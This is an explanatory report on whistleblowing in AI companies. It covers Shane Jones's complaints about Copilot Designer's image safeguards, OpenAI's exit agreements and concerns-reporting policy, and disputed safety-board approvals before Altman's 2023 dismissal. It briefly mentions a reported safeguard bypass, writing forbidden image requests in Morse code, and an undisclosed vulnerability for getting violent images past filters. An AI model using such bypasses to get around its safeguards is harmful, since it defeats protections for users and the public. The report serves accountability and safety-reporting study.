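Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports by email. According to Jones, the emails went to five employees, who gave him no tracking number and no promised response time. He contrasted this with the company's system for cybersecurity threats, and said he knew of no way to track a responsible AI issue from first report to resolution. If the senior leader's remark to him was accurate, an employee could report a fault in Copilot Designer to that office without the people who ran it ever hearing about the fault.

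In his internal post of 14 February, Jones asked the company to take Copilot Designer off the market while it fixed the problems. When that failed, he raised Microsoft's advertising of the product with the FTC, which polices misleading advertising. Microsoft had promoted Copilot during the Super Bowl with the tagline "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." Its Android app was rated "E for Everyone", and Jones told the FTC that he had unsuccessfully asked the company to change this to "Mature 17+" and add warnings. This complaint did not depend on the December vulnerability, since even without it parents might want to know what the tool could draw when a child typed something innocent.

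He asked the board committee for three investigations into whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board, why managers kept marketing products with known risks, and whether the company's system for reporting AI incidents was adequate.

### What the companies disputed

Microsoft told GeekWire that it had looked into Jones's report and found that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in its image generators. OpenAI said it had looked into the report immediately after receiving it and had reached much the same conclusion about its own safety systems.

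These denials are hard to test because none of the published letters describes the technique. An image generator usually has several safeguards. OpenAI said it removed the most explicit material from the training data, refused some requests and filtered finished pictures before users saw them. If the technique defeated one safeguard but not another, Jones could be right that he had bypassed "some" safeguards and the companies could be right that the filters still worked. But Jones also wrote that the vulnerability let people create disturbing, violent images, and a working filter on finished pictures should have stopped those. Perhaps the filter judged the pictures acceptable, or OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability by the time anyone tested it. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the technique and the date and settings of each company's test.

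The denials do not address the second complaint, because a user who types "car accident" is not bypassing anything. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* independently supports that complaint. It describes what an editor there found when he tried Copilot Designer on the day of Jones's March letters. The prompt "Jewish boss" repeatedly produced antisemitic stereotypes, and he also obtained an image of an "Elsa-branded pistol", a reference to the Disney character, decorated with snowflakes. The article is an opinion piece about a handful of prompts, so it does not show how often ordinary users saw such images, but it does show that Copilot Designer's safeguards were letting offensive images through in March.

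Jones also argued that both companies had known of the problem from the start. He quoted OpenAI's October 2023 system card, in which the company acknowledged that harmless prompts could occasionally produce "suggestive or borderline racy content", particularly in images of women. The passage concerns an early version of DALL-E 3, so it is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the tendency before release, but whether the fault persisted in Copilot Designer has to be judged from later images. Jones gave the board committee an archive of more than 200 images.

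Microsoft and Jones also disagreed about procedure. Microsoft said it had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test his concerns before he went public. Jones replied that he had done so on 1 December, and quoted the message closing his case. Microsoft then added that it had encouraged him to report to OpenAI because the report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed on his feedback. By 14 December Jones had reported the flaw inside Microsoft, followed the advice to go to OpenAI, and heard nothing back, so it is difficult to see what else he should have done before then.

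A Microsoft spokesperson also said the company had arranged for Jones to meet staff who worked on responsible AI, according to AIWI's *Shane Jones*. On the evening of 30 January, Jones told GeekWire that Microsoft had still not contacted him to discuss his concerns. Both statements could be true if the meetings took place later.

### What changed in the products

Microsoft added protections to a related tool, Microsoft Designer, in January, before Jones wrote to lawmakers. Journalists had traced fake nude images of the singer Taylor Swift to online groups that used the tool, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that the company made the changes after that coverage. Jones called the images an example of the abuse he had warned about, but that does not prove that anyone used the particular vulnerability he had reported.

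The changes to Copilot Designer are easier to connect with Jones. By 8 March, the tool blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", The Decoder reported, citing CNBC. It also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Jones had complained about "pro choice" and the rifles in an internal post on 14 February, where he wrote that he had reported the rifles before. The reported fix came more than three weeks after that post, but two days after CNBC's story and his letters to the FTC and the board.

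The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the internal complaint. But Microsoft told CNBC that it continually monitors and adjusts its filters, and engineers may have begun making the changes in February. The changes were narrow. Blocking a phrase prevents one way of getting a bad picture but doesn't change what the model tends to draw, and The Decoder noted that the generator still produced violent car crashes and Disney characters.

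AIWI, the whistleblower group, credits Jones's escalation with safety updates and a public acknowledgement from OpenAI. OpenAI publicly thanked him for finding that users could obtain forbidden pictures by writing their requests in Morse code, which was separate from his claim of December 2023. It also met him to discuss his concerns. Neither event means that OpenAI accepted the December claim, which it had publicly rejected.

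The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter and declined to comment further, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). AIWI found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board acted on any of his requests. Either may still have acted, since the FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential and boards seldom publish their deliberations. Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer in response to his warnings, and Jones still worked for the company when AIWI wrote up his case.

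### A fault with two possible owners

Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful pictures from the same model, because OpenAI used different safeguards there. This makes it hard to say who is at fault for a harmful picture.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model produces 100 unsafe pictures from 10,000 harmless requests. OpenAI's filter stops 95 of them, so ChatGPT's users see 5. Microsoft's filter stops half, so Copilot Designer's users see 50. Microsoft could reduce that 50 to 5 by matching OpenAI's filter, or OpenAI could do so by retraining the model to produce a tenth as many unsafe pictures. Each company can truthfully say that the other could fix the problem, and an engineer who reports it to either may be referred to the other.

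Referring Jones to OpenAI made some sense in December, when he was reporting a weakness in DALL-E 3 itself. It would have made much less sense for his later complaints about Copilot Designer, because OpenAI could not change Microsoft's filters, advertising or app age rating. Microsoft's own rules also made its staff responsible for the risks of models they had not built. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published two months after Jones's March letters, describes requirements formalised in 2023. Teams using a ready-made model had to review what was known about it and then identify, measure and manage the relevant risks.

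The deploying company did have an owner on paper. The gap was in getting a report from an employee outside the team to that owner, and then telling the employee what the owner had decided. The company that receives such a report could keep the case open until the other company confirms it has taken over the case, and each could record which part of the fault it will fix. A report about a product's own safeguards should stay with the company that sells the product, even if a better model would also help.

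Jones pointed out that when Google's Gemini chatbot produced offensive historical pictures in February 2024, Google quickly suspended the chatbot's ability to generate images of people. Google had made both the model and the product, so it had no partner to refer complaints to. But the public ridicule it was facing may explain its speed just as well.

Microsoft has since described a larger operation. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that in 2025 the company formalised incident response playbooks on 13 topics, and that its Security Response Center processed more than 11,000 submissions. That total does not separate employees' reports from outsiders' or show how many led to a fix. Microsoft now also has its own image models, called MAI-Image, and a complaint about one of them would need to go to only one company.

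### What only Microsoft's files could settle

In March 2024, Jones still did not know whether Microsoft had delivered his LinkedIn letter to OpenAI's board or had simply made him delete it. Microsoft said that a senior product leader shared Jones's "feedback", but the leader could have sent the technical report without the letter, and to an engineer rather than a director. The leader's message would show what was sent, to whom and when, and OpenAI should also have a copy.

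The legal department's instructions to Jones's manager would show who wanted the letter removed and why. They might also show whether the lawyers objected only to a public post or to any contact with OpenAI's board. Microsoft could claim legal privilege over the instructions, but a judge who viewed its lawyers as Chief Judge Gonzalez Rogers viewed Meta's might ask whether they were giving legal advice or managing publicity. Either way, Jones would still be free to describe what he had posted.

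The notes of Microsoft's investigation would show whether its staff tested the technique Jones reported, and whether they did so in December or only when reporters called in January. The Office of Responsible AI's mailbox would show whether anyone forwarded his emails. An entry dated before 6 March in the engineers' log of filter edits would mean that work on the March changes had begun before his letters became public.

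## OpenAI's exit agreements and its policy for raising concerns

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI set out this penalty in their exit papers, which also forbade them to mention it, so few outsiders knew about it.

OpenAI withdrew the threat six days after the press exposed it. The company has since published a detailed policy on how staff should raise concerns, one of the few such documents that outsiders can read.

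### How the exit agreements worked

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company. A confidentiality agreement forbids only revealing the company's secrets, so an engineer who has signed only that may still call her old employer reckless. A non-disparagement clause would forbid this criticism even if all her evidence came from newspapers.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. According to the passage that Willison quotes, it banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares or similar units of ownership that they had already earned by staying at the company long enough.

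OpenAI asked departing staff to promise silence and offered in return only the equity they had already earned, Vox reported on 22 May after obtaining hundreds of pages of documents. Companies often pay something extra for such a promise. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign or lose their equity, but in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

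One former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him papers with a different threat. Anyone who did not sign would be barred from future tender offers, which private companies arrange so that staff and former staff can sell their shares. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so someone barred from tender offers might own $2 million of equity and be unable to turn any of it into cash. Vox pointed out that OpenAI could bar people in this way and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

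The secrecy meant that outsiders could learn almost nothing from former employees' silence. If 100 people have left a company and none complains, outsiders would normally take that as a mildly good sign. Under OpenAI's agreement, they would hear almost nothing whether 5 or 50 of those people had left in alarm. Even many of OpenAI's current employees did not realise what was happening, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

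### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing the exit agreement. A LessWrong user, simeon_c, suggested that funders reward him for this, and another user asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI, the whistleblower group, values the equity at about $2 million. If both estimates are right, the family had about $2.35 million with the equity and $350,000 without it.

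Someone in that position had these options:

| Decision on leaving | Family's wealth | Freedom to criticise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | $2.35 million | None |
| Sign, then criticise | As little as $350,000 | Only by breaking the agreement |
| Refuse, under the original threat | As little as $350,000 | Yes, without revealing secrets |
| Refuse, under the later threat | $350,000, plus $2 million in shares that might be impossible to sell | Yes, without revealing secrets |

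Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI but wasn't yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. An engineer might give up $2 million to reveal proof of an imminent disaster, but probably wouldn't do so to raise a moderate concern, even though moderate problems are more common and often easier to fix.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could discuss. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, including that of people who had refused to sign, so he should have kept his shares.

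### The apology and the releases

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in the documents since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

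The leaked documents make these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed the separation letter, which plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave the company broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew about the clauses. A signature doesn't prove that an executive read every clause, but when Vox asked how these clauses got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

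On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

OpenAI released "a majority" of past employees from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Mutual clauses often come from individually negotiated departures, so those still bound may include senior people who know a great deal.

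According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five releases were publicly confirmed. OpenAI may have released more, since most people have no reason to announce a release, but anyone still bound by a secret agreement could not say so publicly either.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compares statements by former OpenAI employees to "warrant canaries". Some internet companies state on their websites that no government has secretly forced them to hand over customers' data. If one ever does, they can remove the statement without breaking a gag order. Former OpenAI employees could similarly declare that no agreement stops them criticising the company. A missing declaration would be only weak evidence of such an agreement, because some people just value their privacy.

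OpenAI kept some control over former employees' wealth after the May apology because its incorporation papers gave it complete discretion over who could sell shares in a tender offer. Vox noted that the company had not promised to include its critics. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that the company did not expect this to change, but the statement did not commit OpenAI to continuing the practice.

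### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, seven had left OpenAI and four still worked there. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The thirteen argued that AI companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments and none to share it with the public, which left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

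The letter asked companies to adopt four principles. OpenAI had already begun to meet the principle on non-disparagement in May, and its current policy covers parts of the other three.

| Principle | OpenAI's position since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism of the company | Removed from standard exit papers in May 2024 |
| A verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board and regulators | An anonymous line run by the Compliance team, which decides whether a safety concern goes to the board |
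| A culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets | Encouragement of debate inside the company |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail | Protection for reports to authorities, but for public disclosure only in limited cases under EU law |

"Verifiably" is the hardest part of the second principle to satisfy. OpenAI states that it cannot use the line's metadata (such as when and where someone sent a message) to identify an anonymous reporter. An employee has no obvious way to check this before relying on it.

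AIWI names seven of the signatories. They include Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind at the time, but none of the four who were then at OpenAI.

The letter contained few specific allegations. In the accompanying New York Times interview, Kokotajlo made only one, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) suggested that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but also criticised such letters for not connecting general fears to particular products and decisions.

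The letter's lack of detail is poor evidence of whether its signatories knew of a serious concealed fault, because people who merely disliked the company's direction might have written the same letter. A regulator could tell which was the case in a private hearing, where the signatories could give details without publishing trade secrets.

OpenAI agreed in reply that rigorous debate was crucial and said it would keep engaging with governments and civil society. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing California's SB 53 and a proposed federal whistleblower law, but acknowledges that the direct link is unknown.

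### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The following month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In a press release, their law firm called the agreements illegal and asked the SEC to investigate (Luskin, 2024). The complaint covered staff contracts generally, so OpenAI's promise in May to stop using one clause did not resolve it.

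The whistleblowers alleged four main faults:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about violations of securities law.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up compensation they could receive as whistleblowers.

The waiver of compensation matters because the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a large penalty. If a tip led to a $50 million penalty, the informant could receive $5 million to $15 million. This could more than make up for the loss of $2 million in equity, but not if the employee had signed the reward away.

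SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A case can rest on the contract's wording, without proof that a particular employee stayed silent because of it. The SEC does not judge whether AI models are safe.

One of the whistleblowers told the Washington Post that the contracts signaled that the company did not want employees talking to federal regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported. Protected disclosures are reports that employers cannot legally punish employees for making. OpenAI also pointed out that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints,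 lawmaker demands*.

Neither answer addressed what earlier contracts had required. An employee whose contract required them to ask permission before speaking to an agency might reasonably have done so, especially because OpenAI did not publish the policy until October.

Members of Congress demanded information about OpenAI's safety practices, and on 1 August a senator expressed concern to Altman that the agreements were stifling protected disclosures. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so it could have dropped the complaint, or still be looking into it, without outsiders knowing.

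### What the current policy promises

OpenAI's current policy (OpenAI, 2026) dates from 12 January 2026 and applies to employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees, whom OpenAI had threatened through its exit agreements, only in an appendix on the EU, where the law requires companies to protect them.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from reports of an "AI Safety Concern". Misconduct includes breaches of law or company policy. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in testing and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. An intentional breach of a safety policy is also misconduct, so one event may fall into both categories.

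In misconduct cases, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and discusses the findings with teams such as HR. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a case.

OpenAI gives safety concerns a review, which it explicitly distinguishes from a formal investigation. It prefers staff to raise concerns first in ordinary discussions, because judging them requires a lot of context, but staff can go to Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can conclude that they are, or refer the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

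The hypothetical engineer whose model solved 19 tasks when the safety report gave only 4 could use the policy to ask Compliance whether the safety committee had seen her result. The committee hadn't, so Compliance could send the figure of 19 to the committee or the board.

OpenAI does not promise to pass on an objector's original words, let her correct a summary of them, or record why the committee disagreed. If Compliance wrongly decides that the committee already knows enough, the policy gives her no right of appeal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure offers more protection here, because an objector can mark up the summary before it goes into the file.

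OpenAI also sets target response times for reports of misconduct but not for safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30. For certain complaints, including retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises that Compliance will follow up with anonymous reporters and tell them when the review has ended, which might be months after the model's release.

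Under the policy, Compliance tracks each concern, but OpenAI does not say how long it keeps the file or whether the person who raised the concern may have a copy. The policy treats taking documents outside the company's computer systems as theft unless the law protects it, so an employee who keeps her own evidence could face the same accusation as Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired for moving files.

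OpenAI promises to share a reporter's name and information only with people who need them. The content of a complaint can still identify an anonymous reporter. If only three people ran a particular test, a manager who reads a detailed criticism of it will suspect one of those three. For EU staff, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorised personnel without explicit consent, unless the law requires it.

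All staff may report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy names the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, among others, and forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith. It treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct.

EU law may protect public disclosure, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the employee reasonably believes that someone may destroy evidence. An engineer in Dublin who learns that her manager is about to delete test results could therefore have more protection for going to a newspaper than the policy offers an engineer in San Francisco.

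### What changed in January 2026

The older policy, OpenAI (2024), was only three pages long. Most changes since then favour employees, but OpenAI dropped one useful protection.

| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety objections that allege no breach of law or policy | Referred to the team responsible for the decision | Reviewed by Compliance with experts |
| Replies | Possible feedback, case by case | Target dates for misconduct; notice when a safety review ends |
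| Reports to outside authorities | "Does not prohibit" them | Always allowed, without notice and without retaliation |
| Employees' own investigations | Staff asked not to conduct them | No such request |
| Anonymous reporters | Staff forbidden to seek out their identity | No such ban |

Under the old rules, an engineer's objection to a launch might have gone back to the people who approved the launch. The new review at least involves someone else. Dropping the request not to investigate also helps, because safety engineers often need to rerun a test to check whether a concern is justified.

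OpenAI's reason for dropping the ban on identifying anonymous reporters is less clear. It may have thought that the technical protections and the general ban on retaliation made the rule unnecessary, or someone may have left it out by accident while rewriting the document. But the old rule prohibited the search itself, so an employee could object to a manager trying to identify a reporter before any punishment followed. The new contents page lists a "Revision History" that the document does not contain, and readers can discover that the ban is gone only by comparing the two versions.

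### Comparisons with Anthropic and other developers

The most detailed outside assessment is AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy against international standards, with help from whistleblowing specialists, and made 13 recommendations. It found that the new policy significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical.

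AIWI's count combines partial and substantial improvements. It also leaves out what OpenAI already did well, because the recommendations dealt with weaknesses in the old policy. The count therefore can't be read as a score of 62%. Not all the changes can be credited to AIWI, because OpenAI told it that a revision was already under way.

AIWI praised the role of Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. It did not mention that the deadlines appear only in the part on misconduct. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from lawyers and executives, and it found no figures on how well the system works. OpenAI also did not rule out claiming legal privilege over discussions about a report, so an employee who sued for retaliation might be unable to see what managers had told the lawyers about her complaint. AIWI noted that the policy also leaves out several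 commitments that California's SB 53 requires.

AIWI called the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, but had few others to compare it with. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. AIWI thinks this makes it unlikely that their systems are stronger. That inference is weak, since a company may have a good internal procedure that its lawyers advise against publishing. Still, outsiders cannot give a company credit for rules they haven't seen.

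Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's commitments on how to test and safeguard increasingly capable models. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew describes OpenAI's revision as following similar steps by Anthropic and suggests it could pressure other developers.

The two documents cover different kinds of complaint. Suppose the RSP required a particular test and Anthropic skipped it. An employee could report that as a breach, and an investigator could compare the rule with the test records and reach a fairly definite answer. It would be much harder to use the same procedure to argue that the RSP required the wrong test. If Anthropic later removed the requirement, skipping the test would no longer be a breach, however dangerous the model. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern would cover all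 three complaints, but OpenAI promises only a review, which is less than a formal investigation.

Anthropic's staff may have other channels that the published policy does not describe. The Future of Life Institute tries to fill such gaps by asking companies about their rules, including unpublished ones. Its November 2025 comparison lists companies' answers to the same questions, many of them chosen from fixed options. One option is that staff can report misleading statements made to regulators, the public or evaluators about AI capabilities, which would cover many cases of rewording. All four companies whose answers it shows said they protect reports made in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if the employee isn't certain of a violation.

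These answers are hard to check, although they are easy to compare. In an earlier round, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had a non-public policy and explained that the policy applied only to its own employees. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose not to answer the section. Comparisons also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's answer that it had no deadlines, for example, came before the January revision.

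### From written policy to practice

An employee may not be able to enforce a company's published promise not to retaliate. Most American workers are employed "at will", meaning that either side can normally end the job without giving a reason. AIWI warns that contracts with such terms typically preserve management's discretion, regardless of internal policy. An employee who loses her job after raising a concern may therefore have to rely on a whistleblower law that covers that kind of concern.

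AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure does not establish this. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report internally and 50 go straight to a regulator. If employers punish 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, internal reporters make up 90% of the cases, but their risk is about 9%, compared with 20% for those who went to a regulator. To judge how risky a company's channel is, one needs to know how many people used it without suffering retaliation, and OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to publishing that number.

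OpenAI's security team looked for the sources of leaks using a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, according to February 2026 press reports summarised in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. Staff gave it news articles, and it identified which employees had access to the leaked information. The account depends on one anonymous person and concerns leaks to the press, which OpenAI forbids. It does not show that anyone has used the tool to identify someone who contacted the Integrity Line. But the same method could work on a detailed anonymous complaint, and since January the policy has contained no explicit rule against trying to identify the person who made it.

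OpenAI also forbids both retaliation and the mishandling of confidential information, so the policy alone cannot settle a dispute over why someone was fired. When the company fired three safety researchers in October 2026, it said they had mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers called this a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

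## Disputed safety approvals at OpenAI before November 2023

A company director who hears that a safety committee has approved a new feature has little reason to object to it. A false report of approval can therefore prevent an objection, leaving none to reword or delete.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, and he was reinstated within days. Insiders and reporters have since described three occasions when the directors or a senior executive allegedly got a false or incomplete account of a safety approval. Two concerned GPT-4 and the third GPT-4 Turbo, a later version.

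### The deployment safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a committee called the deployment safety board. Its job was to review new models before release, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which governed the company and could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. A committee of only OpenAI staff would have had little say over the products Microsoft built on OpenAI's models.

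Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time and that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, according to Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom. Nobody had a clear-cut way to test whether a model was safe, so approval meant only that the safety board had looked at a model and decided to let it go ahead. A director might still have wanted to know which features the safety board had approved.

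### Three features of GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, a few months before GPT-4 came out, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account, which comes from the journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote about Altman's dismissal in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025.

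Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in The New Yorker in April 2026. Farrow wrote that Toner asked for the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow.

If Farrow is right, Toner compared what Altman had said with a written record and did not have to rely on her memory. But outsiders have only journalists' descriptions of that record, so they cannot check whether the safety board had rejected the other two features, asked for more tests or not yet reviewed them. The answer would affect how serious the alleged misstatement was, because a chief executive who expects approval next week may carelessly speak as if he already has it, but is much less likely to make that mistake after a refusal.

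Hagey's and Farrow's accounts agree, but Toner may be the original source for both, so they should not be treated as independent evidence. Toner made a more general accusation on a podcast in 2024, saying executives had given the directors evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she also described a pattern of deceit and Altman's "manipulation" of board processes in video testimony shown in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She has therefore made the general accusation under oath, but the detail about three features is known mainly from the press.

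### The test in India

Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. Microsoft would be responsible for skipping the approval, and Altman for not telling the directors. An investigator could check whether Microsoft had permission by comparing the safety board's decisions with the date of the test. To judge Altman, the investigator would also need records of when he learned of the test and what he told the directors at their next meeting.

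In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that GPT-4 in Bing was inadequately tested, probably referring to the same episode. Microsoft denied the claim.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the 2026 trial, lists the Indian episode among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. It calls the episode a deployment, while the summary of Hagey's reporting calls it a test. Companies often test a product on a few users before launching it, and a manager might think such a trial needs no approval. To prevent this misunderstanding, a safety board has to define what counts as a release, for example any use of the model by people outside the two companies.

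Tasha McCauley, another director, testified about concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Her sworn testimony is better evidence for the claim about his candour than for any particular claim about what Microsoft did in India.

Directors would find an omission like this harder to catch than a false statement. When Altman said that the safety board had approved three features, Toner could ask to see the approvals, but she had no claim to check if he said nothing about India.

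### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave the most direct evidence of the three disputes. In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

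Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she testified. To be safe, she made sure the safety board reviewed the model. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Murati spoke to both Altman and Kwon, so her testimony is good evidence that their accounts differed, but weaker evidence of why. Altman may have lied, misremembered, or treated a lawyer's passing remark as a decision. Kwon's own account of what he told Altman would help distinguish these possibilities. If Murati is right that the model eventually went to the safety board, her intervention prevented the exemption from taking effect.

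Murati was the first person to sign the letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave over Altman's removal, and she testified that the dismissal had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She wanted Altman back, so she had little obvious reason then to invent a story against him. But she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and she described her criticism of him as "completely management related".

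Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had included the same episode in a 52-page memo to three fellow directors in autumn 2023. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (deployment safety board). Lawyers in the Musk case questioned Sutskever about it under oath on 1 October 2025.

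Much of what he said weakened the memo as independent evidence. He said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against a review. He said he had thought he knew Altman's position but had known it only second-hand, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

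Sutskever's concessions that helped OpenAI call for some caution, because he still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. But they are easy to believe, since the memo named colleagues whom the directors might want to interview, and he knew of no discussion about doing so. For the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, then, the evidence from Murati and Sutskever comes down to her account and her screenshots. The screenshots may be the most useful part, because they show messages people wrote before anyone was preparing for a trial.

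Later compilations can make such evidence look broader than it is. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", which two watchdog groups published in 2025, as a collection of complaints, press reports and insiders' accounts, much of it already public. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

### Approvals that directors can read

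Toner and Murati each discovered a discrepancy by checking what Altman said with his supposed source. Toner asked for documents, and Murati asked the lawyer. In her testimony, McCauley discussed a story in which Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner. A director could also expose that by calling McCauley. But people make such checks only when they already have doubts, so a busy director who trusts the chief executive will seldom make them.

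A written list of approvals would make the check routine. For example, the safety board of an invented company might record its decisions on three features like this:

| Feature | Decision | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
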